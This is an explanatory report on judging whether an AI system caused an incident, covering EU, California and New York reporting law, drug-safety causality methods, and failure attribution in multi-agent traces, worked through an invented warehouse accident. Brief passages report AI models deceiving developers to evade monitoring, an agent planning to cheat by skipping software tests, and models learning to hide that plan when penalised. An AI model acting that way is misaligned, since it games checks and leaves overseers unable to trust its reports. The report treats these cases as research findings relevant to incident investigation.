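The draft gives four examples of indirect causation. One is the misread scan that misleads a doctor. In another, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In the third, a lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. In the fourth, an employer considers only the applicants a biased system let through. In all four, a person or an organisation acts on the system's output, and the system still counts as a cause.

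The next paragraph of the draft narrows this. Causation counts only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and if the incident was not due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users".

The doctor in the first example made an error, so the exclusion must cover only "unexpected" errors by a user. Trusting software too much is an expected error. Article 14 of the Act calls it automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it.

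"Due to" is harder to interpret, because the Commission gives no test for it. If it means that the user's error was the *only* cause, the exclusion adds almost nothing, since the system would not have been a cause anyway. If the error only has to be one of several causes, a provider could exclude many accidents in which somebody approved or overlooked something. The first reading fits the Act better, because the definition of a serious incident covers harms that a system "directly or indirectly" leads to and has no exception for user error.

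Parts of the exclusion can be judged within hours. The manual will usually show what the system was for, and logs and witnesses will often show what the user did. Judging whether the error was unexpected depends on the provider's risk assessment, earlier complaints and how other customers use the system. The provider holds most of this evidence and benefits from calling the error unexpected. It may take the whole investigation to establish whether the incident was due to the error. Only extreme cases can be decided quickly, such as when a user asks the scheduling agent for medical advice.

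Except in a case like that, a provider that has just heard of an accident should therefore not rely on the exclusion. It can report the incident and describe what the user did wrong. Medical-device law shows that regulators do not need the exclusion. The US rules count user error in general. The EU definition of a device incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote to its draft, includes errors caused by a device's ergonomic features.

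### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

California's SB 53 uses the phrase "materially contribute" without defining it. The phrase appears in the definition of a catastrophic risk in AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

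The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and also leaves the phrase undefined. Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned New York's law with California's, according to a summary by the law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Both laws make an exception for harm "caused by a frontier model in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The legislators evidently thought that a model could help cause a harm without materially contributing to it. "Materially" therefore seems to set a minimum size for the contribution, and showing that the harm would not have happened without the model may not be enough. For example, if a model wrote only the installation instructions for a piece of malware, its developer could accept that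 the attack would have failed without them and still argue that the contribution was immaterial.

Both laws also exclude risks from information that the model gives out if the same information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exception resembles a but-for test, because the attacker could have looked the information up elsewhere. Under the NESS test, the model would still be a cause if the attacker used its answer.

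"Materially contribute" matters for only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report, which is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if it "results in" death or injury, and loss of control of a model if it is "causing" death or injury. These words look more like a but-for test. The US Supreme Court read "results from" in a federal drug law as a but-for test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), although state courts need not read SB 53 the same way. A developer may therefore have to apply a different causal test to a single injury than to a disaster.

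The remaining kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has to judge how dangerous the behaviour was, but does not have to trace an injury back to it.

In both states, the reporting form must include the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer will have to interpret the causal words when it reports. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm, which means a company that reports within 72 hours can still dispute causation in court.

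### Why reporting can require less than liability

It makes sense to demand stronger evidence of causation for liability than for reporting. A mistaken finding of liability can cost a company a great deal of money and is much harder to correct than a mistaken report, which leads to some hours of work and perhaps some unwelcome attention.

The European Commission describes the Article 73 duty first of all as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. An authority that receives reports from many companies can find patterns that no single company could see. Evidence may also disappear before anyone is sure what it means. This is the rationale act legal gives for reporting by developers of general-purpose models, since the signs that lead up to an incident are often scattered and easily lost.

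A pattern across incidents can help show whether a system contributed to them. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA identified 16 crashes of vehicles equipped by Avride, a developer of self-driving technology. Some vehicles had changed lanes into other vehicles and some had hit stationary objects. Every vehicle had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, so Avride could have argued about whether the monitor should have prevented each crash, but the crashes together suggested a problem with the software. NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2026, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose software might change lanes without yielding.

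If the standard is too strict, the authority will miss patterns like this, and the provider will have more reason to delay its investigation. The incidents reported to the authority will tend to have simple causes and good logs.

If the standard is too loose, the authority receives too many reports to read, and the number of reports measures how widely companies use a system instead of how dangerous it is. A company with a thousand robotaxis will report more crashes than a company with ten, even if its software is safer. The Commission worries about a flood of reports that need no action, but relies mainly on the seriousness of the harm to prevent it. NHTSA similarly uses a list of deaths, hospital visits, airbag deployments and towed vehicles. Seriousness is a better filter for the first hours than a strict causal test, because staff can usually see how bad the harm is long before they know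 why it happened.

### Presumptions of causation in EU product liability

A court may also face a case in which nobody can prove what caused the harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, shifts part of the burden of proof in such cases. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

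An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But a court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". It must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if these are excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, for example because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the National Law Review, the EU eased the claimant's burden because manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person.

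Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the manufacturer fails to, the court presumes the product was defective. A company that never kept a trace may reply that it has nothing to disclose, and the directive does not clearly treat this as a failure to disclose.

But the company gains little from that reply. Without a trace, the claimant can more easily show excessive difficulty, and then only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company must then rebut the presumption, and the missing trace may have been its best evidence. Where the law requires logging, a claimant might add that the lack of logs itself breaches a mandatory safety requirement, which would be another ground for presuming a defect. The company could answer that logging rules do not protect people from forklift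 collisions. Even good records may need work before they help, since a court can order a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form.

The directive is also stricter than the Commission's draft when someone else's mistake contributes to the harm. A third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the injured person's own fault may. Suppose a defect in the warehouse agent and an unexpected error by the supervisor together caused the injury. The provider could owe the worker full compensation, yet argue under the draft that it never had to report the accident. In that case, the standard for reporting would be harder to meet than the standard for liability, when an early warning system should have the lower threshold.

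These presumptions don't bind a provider deciding whether to report, but the first would make a sensible rule of thumb. If a system clearly malfunctioned, and the harm is the kind that such a malfunction usually produces, the provider should treat a causal link as reasonably likely until it finds evidence against it.

### The warehouse under each standard

The table applies the standards to two versions of the accident. In the first, an open alert would have sent the forklift on a route away from the worker. In the second, an open alert would have changed nothing, and the old schedule would have sent the same forklift into the aisle at the same moment. At 04:10, nobody in the warehouse knows which version is true. The table leaves out the dates and the limits on who must report, so that only the causal tests differ.

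| Standard | Did the agent contribute if an open alert would have rerouted the forklift? | Did it contribute if the forklift would have come anyway? | Missing fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Yes | No | How the routing program treats open alerts, and where the old schedule sent the forklift |
| Commission's draft | Yes, unless the supervisor's approval was an "unexpected error" that excludes the accident | No | The same facts, and how often supervisors approve schedules unread |
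| NESS test | Yes | Yes, if the forklift was following the agent's new schedule | Which schedule the forklift had loaded |
| Substantial factor | Probably | No under California's instruction if the judge includes the optional sentence | The routing facts; after that, a judgement about how much the agent mattered |
| Material contribution | Yes | Probably not | How the routing program treats open alerts |
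| "Materially contribute" (California and New York) | No, because one injury is far below the threshold | No | None for this test; evidence that the model had escaped control would raise the separate "causing" test |
| Product Liability Directive | Presumed, if the agent was defective and the injury is typical of the defect | Presumed at first, but the provider could rebut it | Whether the agent was defective, and the provider's routing records |
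| "May have caused or contributed" | Yes | Yes, until someone qualified rules it out | Evidence good enough to rule the agent out |
| Engaged within 30 seconds | Yes if "engaged" means running; no if it means acting | The same | What "engaged" means for a scheduling agent |

In the second version, the agent's schedule counts as a contribution under NESS because the forklift was following it when it entered the aisle, even though the worker would have been hurt whatever the agent did. The old schedule would have had the same effect, but the new one had already replaced it. If open alerts do nothing in this warehouse, closing the alert does not count, because it was not a necessary part of any set of conditions that produced the injury. The agent did both things, so an investigator has to name the particular action under suspicion.

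In the last row, the collision came forty seconds after the supervisor approved the schedule, so the agent's relevant actions fall just outside the thirty-second window. If the agent was still running, it was arguably engaged. The forklift's driving system was certainly engaged, so a thirty-second rule for warehouses would cover the accident because of the forklift, without anyone noticing the agent. Such a rule suits a system that steers much better than one that plans, because harm from a bad plan can take hours to occur.

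The unread approval matters most under the Commission's draft. The warehouse's approval records may show within an hour how long supervisors usually take to approve a schedule. If most approvals take two seconds, a provider that could see those times will struggle to argue that an unread approval was unexpected. If the supervisor normally spends five minutes on each schedule and skipped the check only that night, the provider has a better argument but probably can't prove it before its first deadline.

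At 04:10, the shift manager can already answer yes under the "may have caused or contributed" standard. To apply the but-for test, the manager needs the phone call and possibly a copy of the old schedule. Where the law does not prescribe a standard, a company can reasonably use the looser standard to decide whether to notify somebody and the but-for test to record what it thinks happened. The record should name the test and the action it was applied to. Otherwise, a later reader may take "the agent may have contributed" to mean that the worker would have been safe without the agent.

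## Reaching a provisional finding from partial evidence

A company that has chosen a causal test must still apply it while most of the facts are missing. Taking the questions in a fixed order helps, because the early ones need little evidence and the answer to any of them can end the inquiry.

### Seven steps for the first hours

1. Confirm the harm. Someone should see the injury or damage, or speak to a person who has, and note how serious it is. Silence from the monitoring software proves little. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught only the rest.
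2. List every AI system in the chain, including those nobody suspects. The warehouse has the scheduling agent and perhaps the forklift's driving software. If an AI tool also sorts maintenance tickets and gave the sensor fault a low priority, it belongs on the list.
3. Fix the sequence in time. Machines keep different clocks, so the investigator should compare them using an event that both recorded. The forklift hit the worker forty seconds after the supervisor approved the schedule, but if its clock runs a minute fast, the collision came first and the approval had nothing to do with it.
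4. Ask whether the system's output reached the point of harm. The forklift's own log should show whether it had loaded the new schedule. If it was still following the old one, the new schedule drops out as a cause, though the closed alert does not.
5. Ask what would probably have happened without that output. This is the but-for test, applied to one named action at a time.
6. List rival causes, and note for each whether it could explain the harm without the AI system or only together with it.
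7. State a confidence, with the date and time, and name the facts that would change it. Some incident catalogues label each technical cause "known" or "potential", but a rough percentage tells the reader more.

The judgement itself need not take long. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues tested pharmacy students, who took a median of about ten minutes to review a patient's list of drugs and pick the one most likely to have caused the harm. But the students were given a tidy case file, whereas a shift manager has to assemble one first.

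People in a hurry tend to list only the rival causes they already know about. For AI agents, they can use the framework by Ezell and colleagues as a checklist. It covers the agent's design, including faults in the scaffolding. Such a fault might have cut off the end of the alert before the model read it. The framework also covers the circumstances of the day, including unavailable tools and information that was missing, unclear or planted by an attacker. The warehouse agent may have requested the aisle's status and received an error because it had used up its request quota.

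Recent changes to the system are worth checking early. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a modification of the chatbot's standing instructions, an explanation cited by Ezell and colleagues.

### How drug safety does it

Quick causal judgement is most developed in drug safety. A company testing a drug in the United States has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused, or 7 days if the patient died (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). The patient was usually ill already and may have been taking several other drugs, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the suspected drug.

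Assessors have dozens of methods to choose from. One of the most common is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The assessor reads the whole case and puts it into one of six categories:

- Certain: the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the reaction, it responded as expected when the patient stopped the drug, and it is a specific, recognised effect. If doubt remains, the reaction must also have returned when the patient restarted the drug.
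- Probable: other explanations are unlikely and the response to stopping was reasonable. Nobody needs to have restarted the drug.
- Possible: the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the reaction.
- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation.
- Conditional: the assessor is waiting for more information.
- Unassessable: the information does not allow a judgement.

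The "conditional" category lets an assessor avoid an answer, though it seems suited to the first hours after an accident. A company with a deadline would do better to choose one of the first four categories and list the information it is waiting for.

The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten questions. A total of 9 or more points is definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. An answer of "unknown" scores 0. The points in the table come from *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011). The third column shows how often pharmacists at a children's hospital answered "unknown" in 1,676 cases, as reported in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions* (Murali, Suppes and colleagues, 2021).

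| Naranjo question | Points for yes / no | "Unknown" | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | 3.7% | Incident databases and the provider's complaint log, if they concern the same version |
| Did the reaction come after the drug? | +2 / −1 | 0.3% | System logs, once someone has compared the clocks |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 / 0 | 3.3% | Only for continuing harms, such as a series of wrongly refused loans |
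| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 / −1 | 88.2% | Replaying the same inputs in a test environment |
| Could other causes on their own have produced it? | −1 / +2 | 49.3% | The same question |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 98.8% | Rerunning the other software without the agent's output |
| Did the drug reach toxic levels in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 93.7% | None |
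| Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 / 0 | 96.8% | Rarely any; perhaps error rates under heavier use |
| Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 / 0 | 41.9% | Earlier near misses at the same site |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | 16.2% | Camera footage and medical records |

The pharmacists almost never knew what happened when the patient restarted the drug, took a placebo or changed dose, or whether the drug had reached toxic levels. A case missing those four answers can score at most 8, one point short of "definite", and only 25 of the 1,676 cases were rated "definite". Nearly every case earned two points for timing, so timing hardly distinguished the cases. Gallagher and colleagues note that nobody has justified how many points each answer gets.

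Investigators can easily use timing as evidence that an AI system contributed to a harm, but it has the same weakness as in other fields. An agent that runs all night will have done something shortly before any accident that night, whether or not it contributed.

The question of whether the harm eased once the suspected cause was stopped doesn't transfer well to AI systems. Switching off an agent doesn't heal a worker who has already been injured. Even when the harm is continuing, a company that switches off a suspect system usually changes several other things the same morning, and any of them might explain an improvement.

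Repeating a suspected cause is safer with an AI system than with a drug. Doctors rarely give a patient a suspect drug again because it could cause more harm, but an engineer can give a copy of the agent the same alert a hundred times without hurting anyone. The engineer can then run the routing program without the agent's output, which is roughly equivalent to a placebo test. These tests don't show whether the worker would have escaped, and the replay is weaker evidence if the provider has changed the model since the accident.

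The question about alternative causes also applies here and is just as hard to answer. Gallagher and colleagues found it hard to ever answer "no" because some other cause is nearly always conceivable. The words "on their own" also affect the answer, since the broken sensor could have caused the injury without the agent's help only if the forklift would have entered the aisle anyway.

At 04:10, the agent scores 2 points for timing and 1 because camera footage confirms the accident. It loses a point if the assessor thinks the sensor alone could have caused the accident. The total is therefore 3 or 2, and both are rated "possible". The WHO-UMC system gives the same rating.

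### How far drug assessors agree

Two competent people may put the same case in different categories. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from guessing. When Gallagher and six colleagues applied the Naranjo scale to two sets of 40 cases, kappa was 0.45 and 0.44. They then designed a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, and reached 0.48 on one set and 0.60 on the other.

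Other assessors have agreed less when using the flowchart. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four assessors in South Africa judged 48 cases, with two using the flowchart and two the WHO-UMC system on each case. Kappa was 0.27 for the flowchart and 0.61 for WHO-UMC. All four assessors complained that the flowchart tended to give "probable" when they thought a case was definite. Three of them also favoured one category whichever method they used: one leaned towards "probable", one towards "possible" and one towards "unlikely". The figures are imprecise because there were so few assessors, but they suggest that a more detailed form won't necessarily make people agree.

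Practice on shared cases may help more. In Ha, Kim and colleagues' *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026), three experts missed their target for agreement in a first trial, discussed their differences, and passed a second trial on new cases. They then reached a kappa of 0.76 on 337 drug assessments. Different studies use different cases, so this does not prove that the discussion improved agreement. A company could easily try the same exercise with a few invented accidents before a real one happens.

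Language models can provide a fast second opinion. The models Ha and colleagues tested answered within two minutes, and their agreement with the experts ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. The best model correctly classified about 90% of the "unlikely" cases but only 28% of the "possible" ones, where most AI accidents will start.

In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, a small medical model matched human assessors more than 80% of the time on six of the ten Naranjo questions, but only 53% to 64% of the time on those about timing, alternative causes and objective evidence. Four of the six are the questions that Murali's pharmacists almost always answered "unknown", so agreeing on them may not take much skill. Newer models may do better, but a company should test one on cases like its own before relying on it.

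### The warehouse case in numbers

*A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment* offers an alternative to adding up points. The assessor starts with the odds that the drug caused the reaction and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence: the patient's history, the timing, the nature of the reaction, and the effects of stopping and restarting the drug. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the drug caused the reaction, divided by the probability of seeing it if the drug did not.

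The same arithmetic applies to the warehouse. The inputs here are invented to illustrate the method, because nobody has measured such ratios for scheduling agents.

At 02:40, the shift manager knows only that a forklift has injured a worker and that an AI agent was directing traffic. Suppose that in one in five accidents of this kind, the injury would not have happened without something the agent did. The odds that this is such an accident are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

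The manager opens the alert queue and sees that the agent's account closed the alert for that aisle. Suppose an investigator would find this in 60% of accidents in which the agent's act was necessary and in 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. The ratio might be higher if the queue showed who was using the account, since a person could have logged in with the agent's credentials.

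An hour later, a mechanic finds that the proximity sensor has been faulty for a day. Suppose such a fault turns up in 40% of accidents in which the agent's act was necessary and in 80% of the others. The ratio is 0.5, so the odds that the act was necessary fall to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

The fault lowers the estimate because a forklift that cannot detect people might hit someone on any route, which would explain the injury without the agent. The mechanic could object that a working sensor would have stopped this forklift on every route, so an injury requires a faulty sensor whether or not the agent contributed. If so, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 60%. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether the fault is evidence about the agent at all.

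| Assumptions | At the start | After the closed alert | After the sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: odds 1 to 4, ratios 6 and 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 43% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 9 | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Starting odds of 1 to 1 | 50% | 86% | 75% |
| Closed alert has a ratio of only 2 | 20% | 33% | 20% |
| Sensor fault has a ratio of 1 | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensor fault has a ratio of 0.1 | 20% | 60% | 13% |
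| All the sceptical values: 1 to 9, 2 and 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 2% |

The table shows that the agent's act may well have been necessary, but 43% is much too precise. Each ratio also has to account for the evidence already counted. If the agent automatically issues a new schedule whenever it closes an alert, the new schedule is not a second piece of evidence that it closed one.

The numbers are more useful for deciding what to find out next. Suppose open alerts turn out to reroute vehicles in 95% of accidents in which the agent's act was necessary and in 20% of the others. If the provider's night desk says they do, the estimate rises from 43% to 78%, and the remaining doubt is mostly about where the old schedule would have sent the forklift. If the night desk says they don't, the estimate falls to about 4%. The manager should call the night desk before spending another hour on the sensor.

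### How likely is likely enough to report

A company can make a needless report or miss a necessary one. Let $p$ be the probability that the AI system contributed, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a needless report and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed one. Reporting carries an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and staying silent carries an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

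$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed report is ten times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for reporting is 1/11, or about 9%. The warehouse estimate is above that at both 60% and 43%. At 43%, the agent's act was probably not necessary, but the provider should still report and say that the cause is open.

Ten is a guess, but at 43% the decision does not depend on it, because reporting is justified as long as a missed report is at least about a third worse than a needless one. In the table, only the row with all the sceptical values ends below 9%. The estimate could also fall below 9% if the night desk said that open alerts do nothing, but the provider would then still have to consider the new schedule as a separate action.

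Deciding whose losses to count is harder. The provider bears the burden of a needless report, but much of the harm from a missed one falls on other people, such as workers in the next warehouse that uses the same agent. A provider that counts only its own losses will set the threshold for reporting too high. Legal reporting duties also take precedence over the formula. If a statute requires a report on mere suspicion, or regardless of cause, the company must report even if it estimates only a 2% chance that the AI system contributed.

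### Would a low threshold flood the authorities?

A regulator can receive large numbers of unhelpful reports, as has happened in American drug regulation. According to Mezher, the Food and Drug Administration's office for blood diseases and cancer received an average of 17,686 expedited safety reports a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 48 a day. Officials checked a random sample of 160 reports submitted to the agency in 2015 and found that 86% were uninformative or did not meet the criteria for submission.

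The causal threshold was only part of the problem. More than half of the reports described reactions already listed in the drug's documents, and no change to the causal test would have removed those reports. The agency had also tried to tighten the rules in 2010 to discourage reports with no reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause, but the number of reports rose slightly. The officials blamed fear of liability, unclear thresholds and differences between countries' rules.

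That leaves 22 useful reports out of 160, or about one in seven. If a missed report does ten times as much harm as a needless one, one useful report in eleven would be enough to justify the effort. But one in seven is an average, and the reports nearest the threshold were presumably less useful than the rest. The formula also treats every needless report as equally harmful, but the five-thousandth may bury an important one. An already overwhelmed authority should therefore want a higher threshold than one that receives three reports a month.

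Authorities can also reduce the load without asking for more certainty about the cause. *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators, describes final guidance from December 2025 that requires drug companies to systematically review the accumulating data on serious events across a development programme. After an initial report on the injury, the provider of the warehouse agent could similarly send one analysis of every closed-aisle alert among its customers. If each report also stated how confident the provider was that the AI system contributed to the harm, officials could read the most likely cases first. For now they could not compare these figures easily, since Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way to classify AI incidents at triage.

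### Errors of judgement under time pressure

People often stop at the first plausible cause. The American drug database allows reporters to name only one primary suspect per case. Jung and colleagues examined a sample in which they had deliberately included many patients on long lists of drugs. Experts could identify a suspect in 45 cases, and in 28 of those they found two or more equally strong ones. The suspect that the reporter named was among the experts' choices only 78% of the time, compared with 87% for the students.

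The first plausible cause is often the one that everybody is already watching. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) describes a diabetes drug trial in which investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to it, although three of the five patients had been on placebo. In the placebo groups of two cancer trials, clinicians blamed the study drug for about half of all adverse events. People can suspect an AI agent at the scene of an accident for the same reason, though in a warehouse full of mechanics they might suspect the sensor instead.

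This error is visible in the written finding, which names one cause, cites only evidence that supports it, and omits other possible causes or dismisses them without a reason. A reviewer can ask which fact rules out each alternative.

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical conflict had ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't. After the accident, closing the alert looks reckless, and it seems obvious that a supervisor who read the schedule would have spotted the danger. Phrases such as "should have noticed" are a warning sign of this bias, especially if the finding omits how often the same behaviour did no harm. If the agent closed 300 aisle alerts last month and nobody was hurt, this closure may still have been necessary for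 the injury, but the danger was hardly obvious. A quick check is to give the night's alerts to a supervisor at another site who hasn't heard about the accident, and ask which need attention.

The third error is to treat the system's own explanation as evidence of why it acted. If someone asks the agent at 03:00 why it closed the alert, it will probably give a fluent answer, such as "the alert was out of date". The model generates that answer as new text after the event. An agent that had confused two aisles might give the same answer, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should not change.

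What the model wrote before it acted is better evidence than what it wrote afterwards, though still imperfect. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. The same research found that when developers penalised such thoughts in training, models could learn to hide the behaviour. A stated plan to do something wrong is therefore more informative than the absence of one.

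It is a mistake for a finding to give a reason for the agent's action when the only evidence for that reason is the agent's own statement. The provider can test the reason by changing the fact it depends on. If the agent says it closed an alert because the alert was out of date, an engineer can replay the night's events several times with the original alert and several times with one that is two minutes old. If the agent closes both equally often, the alert's age was probably not the reason.

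## Tracing a failure through an AI agent's steps

Replaying a decision can show why an agent made it, but an investigator first has to find which decision to replay. A trace may contain hundreds of steps, and a failure often starts earlier than the step where it becomes visible.

### How an early error travels

Ordinary software often stops with an error message close to the fault, but an AI agent tends to continue because nothing in its input marks a wrong fact as wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes apparent at step 50, when many later decisions depend on it.

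*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents planned a trip together. At step 73, the accommodation agent recorded the price of one night as the price of a two-night stay. Later agents copied the figure into the itinerary and checked the budget more than once. They corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Anyone skimming the log would see that agents had already checked the budget. Across the study's 1,140 failed runs, the step that introduced the error came a median of 48 steps before the end.

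An error can also persist as a false assumption in a plan. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the file. The problem became obvious only at step 51, when a content filter blocked the agent and it gave an unsupported final answer.

Errors often enter at tool calls. Barke and colleagues examined 170 failed runs in four groups of tasks. In three of the groups, the critical failure was a misread tool output in about a third of runs. In the fourth, it was a misread tool output in a fifth of runs.

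Many errors do no lasting damage. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an agent that fails to find information with one that makes it up. Another agent can notice the gap and search again, but an invented fact is hard to spot and stays in the reasoning to the end. The earliest oddity in a trace may therefore be irrelevant to the failure.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Suppose the provider retrieves the warehouse trace at 06:00 and finds that the warehouse's "scheduling agent" is actually three agents sharing one account: an alert agent, a planner and a checker. Suppose too that an open alert would have kept the forklift out of aisle 14.

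| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert agent | Fetches the alert about aisle 14 and files it under the wrong shift |
| 2 | Alert agent | Misreads the aisle number as 41, finds aisle 41 clear and closes the alert |
| 3 | Planner | Asks the routing program for routes and receives one through aisle 14 |
| 4 | Planner | Writes a schedule that sends the forklift through aisle 14 |
| 5 | Checker | Requests the floor status, receives "aisle 14: obstruction" and passes the schedule anyway |
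| 6 | Planner | Sends the schedule to the night supervisor |

One common definition makes the decisive step the earliest error whose correction would have reversed the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, put it formally. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. For a failed run, the decisive step is

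$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

In the warehouse case, this is step 2, so the alert agent is responsible. Correcting step 5 would also have saved the worker, but step 5 comes later. The definition is the but-for test plus a tie-break that picks the earliest step. The tie-break is only a convention, and it doesn't mean that misreading a number was a worse error than ignoring an obstruction.

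Under the other definition, the decisive step is the earliest point after which failure was inevitable. TraceElephant, another set of failed runs, uses this definition. After step 2, the checker could still have rejected the schedule. Once the checker had passed it at step 5, no software would have stopped the schedule, so the decisive step is step 5 and the responsible agent is the checker. This assumes that the supervisor would have approved anything. If the supervisor might have stopped the schedule after reading it carefully, failure was not inevitable at any of the six steps.

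Small differences in wording can also change which step counts as decisive. In the version by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the investigator corrects one step and then adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive, however trivial. If someone corrected the wrong shift at step 1 and every later step went perfectly, the worker would be unhurt. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this by letting the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. With the right shift on file, the alert agent would presumably still have misread the aisle, so the mistake at step 1 would not be decisive.

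Barke and colleagues call their target the first "unrecoverable" failure, but their annotators looked for the earliest failure from which the agent *does not* recover. The warehouse agents could have recovered from step 2 but did not. The first failure is therefore the alert agent's under the annotators' definition, but the checker's if "unrecoverable" means that the agents *cannot* recover.

In one real run that Zhang, Yin and colleagues had labelled, Barke and colleagues found that the system got past the labelled error by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path.

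To find where an error came from, a provider should look for the earliest error that could have been corrected. To find which safeguard failed last, it should look for the point of no return. Without a definition, "the decisive step" in a finding could mean either.

### Who&When and its three methods

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer real-world questions. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built Microsoft system of five agents that browse the web, open files and run code. Those logs have 5 to 130 steps.

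Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation. They spent about 84 hours in total, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels, and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

The study then tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels in three ways:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
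- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

In 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the all-at-once method was best at identifying the agent responsible for the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while the step-by-step method was best at identifying the step, with 14.2%. On the Magentic-One logs, none of the three methods found the right step more than 9% of the time, and on the longest logs they found almost none. A judge that sees the whole log can compare the agents, but it easily misses a single step among a hundred.

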